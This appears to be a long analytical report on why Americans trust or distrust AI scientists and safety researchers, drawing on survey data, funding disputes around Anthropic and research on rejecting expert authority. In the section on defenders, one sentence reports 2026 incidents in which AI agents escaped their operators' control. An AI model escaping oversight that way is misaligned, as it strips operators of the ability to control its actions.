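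Such laws could still help Anthropic a little if it already does what they require and its large rivals do not. Chip exports might have been a better example for Sacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter controls on advanced chip sales to China for national security reasons, and those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### What the defenders say

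Clark argues that the danger is real and that he can see it from where he works. In an essay quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he compares AI to something grown rather than made, and says that developers do not fully understand the powerful systems they are growing. Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, believes that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

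He is probably right, but sincerity only answers part of the charge, because people can sincerely believe things that are good for their business. The charge of self-interest also comes from Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and the warnings are, if anything, too mild. Shapira said in a debate that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but that the company is still hypocritical, because its building AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so.

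Amodei answered Sacks with a statement about "inaccurate claims". He said he strongly agreed with Vice-President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful applications and minimise harmful ones. That may have helped to show that Anthropic was not hostile to the administration, but it did little to rebut the charge of self-interest. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the other companies trying to develop AI responsibly. He disclosed that his firm had invested in Anthropic, so sceptics will give his endorsement only modest weight.

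A better reply is that a funding source does not refute a claim. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that AI developers themselves see a few per cent chance of human extinction, and that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people also take it seriously. This holds for people who can check the argument, since they can ignore who paid for it. But most people have to rely on testimony, and who funds that testimony does matter.

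Shared funding matters mainly when people judge a view by how many experts hold it, because Goldman's warning about experts who echo one another also applies to groups with a common donor. A donor who funds only people who are already worried can make them more numerous and more visible, even if none of them changed their mind for money. A novice should therefore discount the number of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map, but has no reason to discount a warning from a researcher who takes no money from these donors.

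Adelstein also argued that the donors could not have caused most public worry, because people are anxious about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors talk about extinction. This argument was fair in November 2025 but is less convincing now. In the October 2026 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Either the donors' concerns have reached the public, or the events of 2026, including several incidents in which AI agents escaped their operators' control, persuaded people directly. The timing better fits the explanation that events persuaded people, but a poll cannot rule out the donors' influence.

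### The money on the other side

Industry money also funds opposition to AI regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums. NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* reports that the group raised $125 million to oppose politicians who introduce AI legislation and support those who want minimal oversight. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival committee, Public First Action, which favours safety rules.

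The two committees were on opposite sides of a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $7.6 million against him. The New Republic puts Public First Action's spending in the race at $10 million. Total outside spending exceeded $40 million, and Bores lost.

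The winner, Micah Lasher, had no large backing from an AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either on protecting children, jobs or the environment. He did not distinguish between the company that wanted more safety rules and the one whose president had paid to stop them. If voters see the AI safety debate as a quarrel between two rich companies, researchers who agree with either one may lose credibility, whatever their motives.

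### How Americans rate AI scientists

The most detailed evidence on how the public sees AI scientists comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses the center's national panel to compare public views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and scientists in general. Panel members rated climate scientists in November 2023 and the other two groups in February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents, though only 779 rated AI scientists in 2024.

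They used a five-point scale to answer 13 questions in five groups: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, self-correction and benefit. The table gives the average scores. A higher score is always more favourable to the scientists, even when the question is worded as a criticism.

| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Gap | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
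| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.99 |
| Cut corners for grants and publications | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 | 3.12 |
| Give unbiased conclusions in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 3.31 |
| Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 | 3.08 |
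| Have benefited the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Have benefited people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.29 |
| Peer review catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.22 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 2.90 |
| Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 3.19 |

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports that in 2024, 35 per cent of people agreed that AI scientists "feel superior to others", 10 per cent disagreed and 55 per cent did neither. A score of 2.70 on this item about arrogance is easy to misread as showing that most people disagreed. Scoring strong agreement as 5 would give an average of about 3.3 for 2024, and only reversing the scale produces a figure close to the published 2.69.

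About a third of Americans think AI scientists look down on others, but slightly more, 38 per cent, think so of scientists in general. The 2025 gap of 0.05 could be due to chance. Walter and colleagues label the margins on these averages, mostly 0.03 or 0.04, as standard deviations, but they must be standard errors, because individual answers on a five-point scale vary far more than that. If so, the gap in trustworthiness is more than ten times its standard error.

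AI scientists are rated furthest below scientists in general on trustworthiness, values, benefits and unintended consequences. In their abstract, Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor rating to unintended consequences in particular. AI scientists do score lowest on that item, but scientists in general also score fairly low on it, and the gaps on trustworthiness and on benefit to "people like me" are slightly larger. People doubt AI scientists' integrity and benevolence much more than their competence, where the gap is only 0.26.

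The survey questions do not directly test whether people think AI scientists are self-interested. In 2024, 43 per cent agreed that AI scientists will cut corners if it helps them win grants and get published, only slightly more than the 40 per cent who said this of scientists in general. But many AI scientists work for companies, where they are more likely to be tempted by shares than by grants. The difference was much larger when people were asked about unbiased conclusions. 23 per cent agreed that AI scientists give these to the public, compared with 45 per cent for scientists in general. People suspect bias, but the survey does not show what they think causes it.

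Many respondents had no firm opinion of AI scientists. In charts from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024), 28 per cent agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, against 59 per cent for scientists in general. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed was about 18 points higher for AI scientists, and the share who disagreed was about 14 points higher (figures are rounded). Fifteen per cent agreed that AI scientists share their values, 35 per cent disagreed and about half did neither. People who have never knowingly met or read an AI scientist may have no idea what AI scientists value.

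Annenberg also asked all 1,555 respondents in February 2024 how far they trusted nine groups to act in the best interest of people like them. Forty-six per cent trusted AI scientists at least a moderate amount, compared with 72 per cent for scientists in general, 52 per cent for journalists and 37 per cent for business leaders. AI scientists ranked second from last, closer to business leaders than to scientists in general. Many people may think of them as part of the technology industry.

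Familiarity with AI products does not seem to have increased trust in the scientists who make AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the score for having benefited "people like me" rose from 3.15 to 3.34, which suggests that people found AI more useful, but the trustworthiness score barely changed, from 2.99 to 2.97.

Applying these scores to safety researchers would be a mistake, because "scientists working on artificial intelligence" mostly means people who build it. Someone who rates those scientists low because their work creates new problems agrees with safety researchers on that point, and might rate people who study those problems much higher. The top ranking of university AI researchers in the Bryson Gillette survey is consistent with this. But someone who thinks that AI scientists do not share ordinary people's values may well think the same of safety researchers.

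### Conservatives and liberals

In February 2025, conservatives did not rate AI scientists much lower than liberals did, which suggests that Sacks's charge had not reached his own side. Across the 13 items, the gap was 0.28 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general in the same year and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023.

Walter and colleagues also found that people's ideology explained 31 per cent of the variation in their ratings of climate scientists and 2 per cent for AI scientists, equivalent to correlations of about 0.56 and 0.14. Knowing that someone is conservative therefore helps a lot in predicting their opinion of climate scientists, but hardly helps in predicting their opinion of AI scientists.

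People who used Fox News more rated climate scientists lower, even after controlling for ideology, but in 2025 Fox News use had almost no association with ratings of AI scientists. Ideology predicted support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research.

Conservatives and liberals may agree because they have the same doubts about AI scientists, or because many people had not yet formed a view and no party had told them what to think. The large number of neutral answers supports the second explanation, which would mean that the agreement is fragile. The survey came eight months before Sacks's attack on Anthropic, so it cannot show whether he changed anyone's mind.

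Later surveys suggest that views of AI have started to divide by party, though views of the scientists may not have. The October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found the parties divided over scientists' motives but, as in 2022, found no polarisation over AI itself. A year later, the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Gioino cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

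This is awkward for Sacks, because even most Republicans want more of what he says the safety movement is peddling. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that Democrats now see AI regulation as an advantage for their party, while a few Republicans, most notably Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have distanced themselves from President Trump's support for the industry. If Democrats make the issue their own, Republican voters could come to see safety researchers as partisans, as many of them already see climate scientists.

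### Few people have heard of effective altruism

People can believe that effective altruists control the debate on AI only if they have heard of them. Moss (2023), in *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?*, discusses two surveys that simply asked people about effective altruism, and thinks that most of those who claimed to know of it were mistaken. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, 22 per cent said they were familiar with it. In the other survey, of 6,130 people, which Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* dates to April 2022, 19 per cent made a similar claim.

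Rethink Priorities has since tested this by asking people who claim to know the term to explain it. In the 2025 survey, 12 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2 per cent could explain it even loosely, and about 1 per cent or fewer clearly referred to a core idea or to someone associated with the movement. The rest probably recognised the words "effective" and "altruism". Eight per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up, compared with 5 per cent for longtermism.

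Few people recognise the organisations and individuals in Sacks's story either. Four per cent said they had heard of Open Philanthropy and 20 per cent of Bankman-Fried, compared with 62 per cent for OpenAI. Nearly everyone who worried about AI in early 2025 did not know who funded the research on its dangers.

This means that hardly any Americans could have shared the complaint about effective altruists at that time. The donors could still have influenced public opinion, because propaganda can work on people who have never heard of its sponsor. Sacks's posts and the many news stories about AI safety in 2026 may have raised awareness since then.

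The few people who know effective altruism mostly like it. Between 65 and 70 per cent of them had a positive view and 20 to 28 per cent a negative one, though this group was only about 50 to 110 people, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 5,600 surveyed. Those who had also heard of FTX were more critical. Among people who did not know effective altruism but read a short description of it, 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively. The description was about using evidence to do good and comparing charities, and mentioned AI only as one example of a long-term risk. People who read Weiss-Blatt's description instead might well have answered differently.

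### Who should decide, the public or billionaires?

Americans of both parties do seem to share a broader complaint that very rich people are making decisions about AI without asking anyone. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which both Democratic and Republican voters thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development.

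The poll's sponsor and its question are both reasons for caution. The sponsor was Who Decides, a non-profit whose name is more or less the poll question. Bores launched it that month after losing his primary. Gioino reports that it had raised $10 million and that Bores wants it to unite the AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust behind a shared agenda. Few people of any party would choose billionaires over the public, and the question leaves out elected governments, regulators and the independent experts whom Anthropic's respondents trusted more than governments or companies. AI also ranked last among the 13 issues that Bores's respondents said they cared about, so the preference may be broad but not very strong.

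A poll about campaign money, also from interested sponsors, supports the same conclusion. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. Around 85 per cent were concerned about spending by AI companies and technology executives to influence the 2026 elections. Roughly three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. People tend to object to most kinds of political money, but fewer respondents, about 72 per cent, were concerned about the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC.

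Taken literally, that question covers Anthropic's money for pro-safety candidates as well as Brockman's money against them. Voters who dislike AI money in politics may object just as much when a company spends it on safety.

Politicians who make this complaint also direct it at owners. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports on a September 2026 event in Washington headlined by left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Sanders said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI, with almost no public input. Experts and industry insiders at the event called for stronger controls. For this audience at least, technical experts who warned about AI were allies against the elite.

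### Which complaint, and against whom?

The evidence best supports the complaint that the people who own and run AI companies make decisions without public consent. This complaint appears on both the left and the right, though it is probably less intense than polls from sponsors with an interest in the answer suggest. People also often suspect company leaders of self-interest, as the low trust in their motives shows. Some of this suspicion extends to AI scientists, since many Americans doubt that their conclusions are unbiased or that they act in the interest of ordinary people.

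Condescension is the least supported explanation for distrust of AI scientists. About a third of Americans think AI scientists feel superior, but they think the same of scientists in general, so a campaign to make AI scientists seem humbler would address only a minor part of the problem.

There is no direct evidence that the public holds any of the three complaints against safety researchers as a separate group. Critics can point to concentrated funding and close ties with the companies, which are good reasons to ask for disclosure, but few people outside the debate seem to know about them. If more people learn about them, safety staff at Anthropic will probably be the most exposed to criticism. They work for one of the companies whose owners the public does not want in charge, many of them hold its shares, and the company spends millions on elections in support of the rules they recommend.

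## What makes people reject expert authority?

People accept an expert's authority when they accept a judgement because the expert made it. Some people reject that authority because they think common sense is better than expertise, and others because they doubt the experts' motives or dislike what the experts want done. People may also reject it because an expert's mistake harmed them or because they have seen experts take a side in politics. Researchers have studied all five explanations, but mostly by asking about climate scientists, medical scientists or scientists in general, so nearly all the evidence about AI safety researchers is indirect.

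### Most people trust scientists

Trust in scientists has not generally collapsed. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a five-point scale, where 3 means neither high nor low, and no country had low trust overall.

Respondents rated scientists highest for competence (4.02), lower for integrity (3.58) and benevolence (3.55), and lowest for openness to others' views (3.33). Seventy-eight per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest, and 42 per cent thought they paid attention to what others think. Most of those who did not rate scientists as honest chose the middle of the scale, and only 11 per cent of respondents called them dishonest.

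*How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites a 2018 figure of only 18 per cent of the world's population with high trust in scientists. This is compatible with the moderately high score of 3.62, which is below "somewhat high" but closer to it than to "neither". The paper also criticises researchers for treating all scientific occupations alike, which is a fair worry here because Cologna and colleagues told respondents that scientists study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history and psychology, "among other things". Someone who trusts doctors and historians may not trust people who work on AI, and Annenberg's ratings suggest that many Americans don't.

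Cologna and colleagues also found little evidence that people distrust scientists out of ignorance. University education made hardly any difference in most countries, and trust was no higher in countries with better science literacy scores. They found no credible link between trust and being liberal or conservative in 48 countries, although liberals in the United States trust scientists more. They suggest that what party leaders tell their supporters may matter more than ideology.

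They also warn that a distrustful minority can matter if it includes people in power. In the United States, two White House advisers on AI have publicly accused the AI safety movement of manipulating the public or the law, and their distrust has more influence than that of ordinary citizens.

### Common sense against the academic elite

In 2020, Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer described science-related populism as a set of four beliefs: ordinary people are good and learn what is true from experience; academics are a corrupt elite; the people should decide what gets researched; and the people should decide what counts as true. Someone who holds all four has a reason to reject an expert's claim before hearing the evidence, because they don't think experts should tell people what is true.

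Mede, Schäfer and a colleague wrote a questionnaire, the SciPop Scale, to measure these beliefs, with two questions on each. A person's score is the lowest of their four averages, one for each belief. Someone who averages 5 on three beliefs and 1 on the fourth therefore scores 1, although the plain average would be 4. The rule is strict because a person can think he knows better than scientists without wanting any say over their research. Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) say in *Who supports science-related populism?* that such a person may be anti-intellectual but is not a full science-related populist.

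Interviewers put the questions to 1,050 people in Switzerland by telephone in June and July 2019. Only 2.8 per cent scored 4 or more, and 55.1 per cent scored 2 or less. The strict scoring rule partly explains these low scores, since the mean was 2.22 under that rule but 3.02, almost exactly the midpoint, under a simple average of all eight answers. Respondents were more willing to praise common sense (3.16) than to condemn scientists as corrupt (2.77). Only 2.6 per cent of the calls led to an interview, and people who hang up on a survey about science may well be more hostile to science than those who take part.

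Science-related populists knew less about science than other people and had less contact with scientists, but they were slightly more interested in science. Across 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found that people with populist attitudes trusted scientists less. This is partly true by definition, because agreeing that "scientists are only after their own advantage" counts towards the populism score and also expresses distrust.

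In *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (2020), political scientist Eric Merkley defines anti-intellectualism as a general mistrust of experts and intellectuals. Using the General Social Survey and his own survey of 3,600 Americans, he found that anti-intellectual people were much more likely to oppose scientists' positions on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. When he told respondents in experiments what most experts thought, the most anti-intellectual ones moved further from the experts' position. Hearing populist rhetoric strengthened the effect of mistrust on their responses, even if the rhetoric did not mention experts.

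Merkley could randomise what people read, but not how anti-intellectual they were. His experiments therefore show that a message about expert agreement can backfire with some people, but not whether anti-intellectualism or something correlated with it is the cause.

The evidence on AI only partly fits populism. When Americans say that the public should decide AI's future, they are making a demand much like the third belief Mede and Schäfer describe, but they direct it at company owners. In Anthropic's survey, they trusted independent experts more than they trusted governments or companies, the opposite of what science-related populism predicts.

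The Wisconsin survey of October 2025 supports the same conclusion. Eom and colleagues asked respondents how much of the future debate on AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values, and the average answers were 57 and 42 per cent. A committed populist would presumably give science a much smaller share, though the average could hide two camps at the extremes. Giving values a large share does not amount to rejecting expertise, because how much risk of catastrophe to accept for a given benefit is partly a question of values, and a computer scientist has no special qualification to answer it.

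Eom and colleagues also grouped people by the "cultural authority" they grant science. This measure combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society.

| Answer about AI | Low authority | Moderate authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI research | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |
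| Support federal funding of AI research | 32.0% | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| Support industry funding of AI research | 42.0% | 49.6% | 64.5% |
| See AI as beneficial for society (top two of five answers) | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| See AI as risky for society (top two of five answers) | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Support for AI research is almost 25 points higher among people who grant science high authority than among those who grant it little. Some of this gap is nearly automatic, because people who believe technology benefits society tend to want more of it. Half of those who grant science little authority still support AI research, so people can reject science's authority without rejecting AI.

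The bottom row is more relevant to safety researchers. Perceived risk hardly depends on how much authority people grant science. Those who grant it little are, if anything, slightly more worried. They may therefore agree with a warning about AI, though perhaps not because a scientist gave it.

In the Wisconsin report, the tables that split support for "research" by party, age and education repeat the figures for federal funding. The summary also appears to swap the two figures for college graduates, giving 54.5 per cent for research and 68.7 per cent for federal funding. The research figures in the table above look sound because they come with the correct overall total of 61.2 per cent.

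### Able, but on whose side?

According to Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, people judge a stranger's intentions first and ability second. They see a stranger who seems to be on their side as "warm". An audience can therefore respect scientists' ability and still reject what they say. Fiske and Dupree found that Americans saw scientists, like engineers, lawyers and chief executives, as competent but not warm.

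Susan Fiske has found that many people suspect scientists of wanting research money, wishing to hurt corporations or trying to show their superiority. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, she says that people accept that scientists have the knowledge but that "our intentions are not necessarily trusted". In the later and much larger survey by Cologna and colleagues, scientists also scored much lower for benevolence than for competence, but their benevolence score was still above the midpoint, so "cold" seems too strong a word for how people see them.

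Experiments provide better evidence than surveys like these, which cannot show that doubts about motive cause people to reject experts. In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) showed 1,005 US adults five pairs of invented scientists each in March 2020 and asked them to choose one from each pair for a seat on a local advisory board. The researchers varied the scientists' sex, race, field and employer at random, and half of the respondents also saw each scientist's political party. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how each one affected the choice.

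When no political party was listed, respondents preferred university scientists to government scientists by 9 percentage points. They also rated industry scientists as caring less about the public's best interests than government scientists. Where a scientist works can therefore lower trust in their benevolence, even when everything else about them is the same.

The penalty differed by party, with Democrats preferring university scientists and Republicans preferring scientists from industry. The sample leaned Democratic, so the overall result may exaggerate how much Americans prefer university scientists. The task was also artificial, because the United States has no elected "Board of Scientific Councillors".

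In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), John Besley and colleagues tested how people react to researchers taking a company's money, which is not quite the same as working for the company. They described invented health research projects with different partners. People thought worse of a project that had a company as a partner and were less willing to treat the project's results as legitimate.

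Distrust of experts' motives fits the AI evidence better than populism does. Annenberg's respondents marked AI scientists down much more on trustworthiness and values than on competence. Between May and July 2023, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked 1,099 US adults whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports an average answer of 3.19, with "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. "No" answers must therefore have outnumbered "yes" answers by 27 percentage points.

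A commentary in IPS Journal compares AI with vaccines and genetically modified food. By 2020 only 27 per cent of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe, compared with about 88 per cent of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The commentary attributes falling confidence in vaccines to suspicions that drug companies put profits first and that industry has captured the regulators. This explanation is plausible, and people voice similar suspicions about AI companies, but the commentary does not test whether suspicion caused the fall.

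On Goldman's account, novices can reasonably discount a claim because of the expert's interests, but how much they discount it should depend on what the expert says. If an AI company employee owns valuable shares, his reassurances should count for less than his warnings. The exception is a warning that is good for business, which David Sacks accused Anthropic of giving.

### Rejecting the problem because of the remedy

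People may also deny a problem because they dislike what experts propose to do about it. Campbell and Kay tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one, Republicans considered the same forecast of global warming with one of two proposed remedies. According to IFLScience, when the remedy was taxes or government regulation, 22 per cent accepted that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expected, compared with 55 per cent when the remedy was new technology promoted through the free market.

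Troy Campbell explained the result in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." A Republican who accepts the climate forecast seems partly committed to accepting a tax. If he rejects the forecast, he doesn't have to choose between his beliefs about the climate and his beliefs about government.

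Liberals do the same on other subjects. In an experiment cited by the sceptics' website The NESS (2014), supporters of gun control rated violence by intruders as a more serious problem when the proposed solution favoured gun control than when it did not.

These experiments are good evidence that the proposed remedy can change what people say about the problem. They are weaker evidence that it changes what people believe, because a Republican who dislikes a proposed tax may reject the forecast to express opposition to the tax. Campbell and Kay say only that Republicans' scepticism "may be partly attributable" to the remedies.

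If solution aversion were common in the AI debate, people who dislike regulation would play down the danger whenever the proposed answer was a licence or a pause. The US surveys have not found the gap between conservatives and liberals that this should produce. In the Wisconsin survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to call AI risky. In the AIMS survey, conservatives were as likely as liberals to support slowing AI development, and slightly more likely to support banning the most advanced systems.

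One reason may be that many people had not yet associated AI risk with any party's remedy. The connection is easier to see among politicians and their advisers. But a critic who opposes state AI laws and dismisses the danger behind them may have started from either position, so an outside observer can't tell whether solution aversion explains that critic's views.

A direct test would give all respondents the same warning from an AI safety researcher but vary the proposed remedy. Some could read a proposal for government licensing, and others a proposal for a private market in security testing. If Republicans found the warning more credible when it was paired with the private market, that would show that some of the resistance safety researchers meet is to their policies rather than their evidence.

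Other people object to creating AI at all. Eom and colleagues found that 26.5 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 49.5 per cent disagreed. People who hold this view can accept everything an expert says about risk and still object, so an expert who responds with evidence that a model has passed its safety tests may seem to have missed the point.

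Solution aversion means rejecting a claim because one dislikes the proposed remedy. This is a poor reason, because a remedy's drawbacks aren't evidence about whether the problem exists. It can seem like a better reason when the same experts propose the same remedy for every problem, since that is some evidence about their motives, though not about the problem.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

*Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) is the best-known study of people who distrusted experts for good reason. In it, Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, describes his interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

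The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. About a week later, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium down on the Cumbrian fells. Government scientists and ministers at first said there was nothing to worry about. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area and told farmers the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could bear that, because most of the lambs would not be ready for market until later in the summer. But before the autumn sales the government extended the ban indefinitely, and on a few farms the restrictions lasted until 2012.

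The scientists had mistakenly expected the caesium to bind to the soil soon after it fell, so that sheep would take in less and less of it. This happens in clay soils, where earlier researchers had studied it, but the soils of the fells are acid and peaty. There the caesium stayed available to plant roots, so the grass took it up and the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers could not have corrected the chemistry, but they knew things the scientists needed to know. Officials advised them to keep their sheep in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed for the winter. In one trial, scientists spread a mineral on the ground to absorb the caesium and kept sheep on fenced plots to measure the effect. Farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition if fenced in. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the trial.

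The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Officials told them that the mix of caesium isotopes showed it had come from Chernobyl. Scientists later acknowledged that around half of the caesium had come from elsewhere, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This confirmed the suspicions of farmers who remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire.

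Wynne concluded that the farmers rejected the experts because the experts had been certain when they should not have been and had ignored what farmers knew, not because the farmers misunderstood the science. The resulting mistakes had harmed them. The farmers judged the experts by their track record and their institutions' interests, both of which are on Goldman's list. That gave them good grounds for doubting the same officials' next forecast, though it would have been unreasonable to dismiss nuclear physics.

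One case cannot show how often distrust has this origin, and Wynne chose a group with unusually strong grounds for complaint. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a study of seven European countries, suggests that some of what he found is more general. People who distrusted scientists appealed to evidence much as people who trusted them did. In giving their reasons, both groups said less about scientists than about other actors. The study also describes a feeling of powerlessness against political and economic interests, and recommends addressing it as one way to strengthen trust in scientists.

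Some distrust of scientists is earned. Cologna and colleagues note that scientists have experimented unethically on non-white people, and that some populations have taken part in research less often as a result. A survey would count these populations' low trust as part of the problem of public distrust, even though the scientists were at fault.

AI safety has no close equivalent of the Cumbrian case, in which a known group relied on the experts' forecast and lost money as a result. But safety researchers could make the same kind of mistake. The scientists in Cumbria applied results from clay soils to peat, and safety researchers do something similar when they use laboratory tests to predict how a model will behave in a hospital or school. Nurses and teachers will know things about their work that the testers do not. If a prediction fails, they will remember how confident the testers were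 and whether anyone consulted them.

### Experts who take sides

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans. In the summer of 2021, he showed a randomly chosen group a message about the endorsement. The others saw no mention of it.

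Donald Trump's supporters trusted *Nature* much less after they read about its endorsement of Joe Biden. Their trust in scientists in general fell too. When Zhang offered respondents articles about COVID-19 vaccines, Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement were substantially less likely to ask for the ones from *Nature*. Biden's supporters gained little or no trust in the journal, and hardly anybody changed their mind about the candidates.

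Zhang's study is unusually convincing because it used a real endorsement and measured what people did as well as what they said. Its result fits Fiske and Dupree's account of warmth, since half the country learns from an endorsement that the expert is on the other side. Sonmez and colleagues found the same reaction to invented scientists. Overall, respondents preferred politically independent scientists to those who belonged to a party. Democrats liked independents about as much as fellow Democrats, whereas Republicans favoured only Republicans. Party mattered less when respondents judged a scientist's qualifications, so a partisan scientist seems to lose more trust in her fairness than in her ability.

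This does not mean experts must stay out of policy. In a survey by Cologna and colleagues, only 21 per cent of people disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, and 23 per cent disagreed that they should advocate specific policies. Conservatives and people on the right were less supportive. Zhang tested only the endorsement of a candidate, which is different from recommending a policy.

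AI safety researchers have more public trust to lose than they might think. In early 2025, Americans' ratings of AI scientists had little to do with ideology, but by October Republicans and Democrats differed over scientists' motives. Anthropic may not lose much trust by funding a political committee that favours safety rules, since few people trusted the company to begin with. An independent evaluator such as METR depends much more on seeming impartial, so it would probably lose more trust by endorsing a candidate.

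Trump supporters could reasonably conclude that *Nature*'s editors preferred Biden, and read its editorials with that in mind. Rejecting the journal's vaccine articles because of the editors' politics is harder to justify, since outside researchers write most of its studies and other scientists review them.

### Why surveys cannot rank the causes

The size of a correlation is a poor guide to which of the five causes matters most for AI, as the AIMS survey shows. Bullock and colleagues examined how trust and perceived risk predict support for restrictions on AI. For each attitude, the table gives its simple correlation with support for slowing AI development and its weight once they allowed for the other attitudes and for things like age and education.

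| Attitude | Simple correlation | Weight after allowing for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as a risk | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Trusts AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Trusts AI systems | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Trusts government on AI (three questions) | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Trusts government on AI (one question) | −0.28 | 0.08 |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. People who rate the risk 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale rate their support about three-quarters of a point higher. Perceived risk has an even larger weight, 0.59, in predicting support for bans on the most advanced systems.

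Overall, people who trust government are less likely than others to want AI slowed down. But they also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust these see little need for restrictions. When Bullock and colleagues compare people with the same level of trust in AI companies and systems, those with more trust in government are slightly more likely to support slowing down.

The direction of cause and effect is also unknown. Worry about AI may lead people to want regulation, or people who already want AI companies reined in may be readier to see danger. Campbell and Kay showed that people's opinion of a remedy can change how they describe the problem. Both explanations could be true, and a single survey gives the same correlation either way. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation. They also asked about governments, companies and AI systems,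 not about experts, so their results bear on expert authority only indirectly. If safety researchers persuade people that AI is dangerous, support for restrictions may rise, but we can't tell from the survey who can persuade them.

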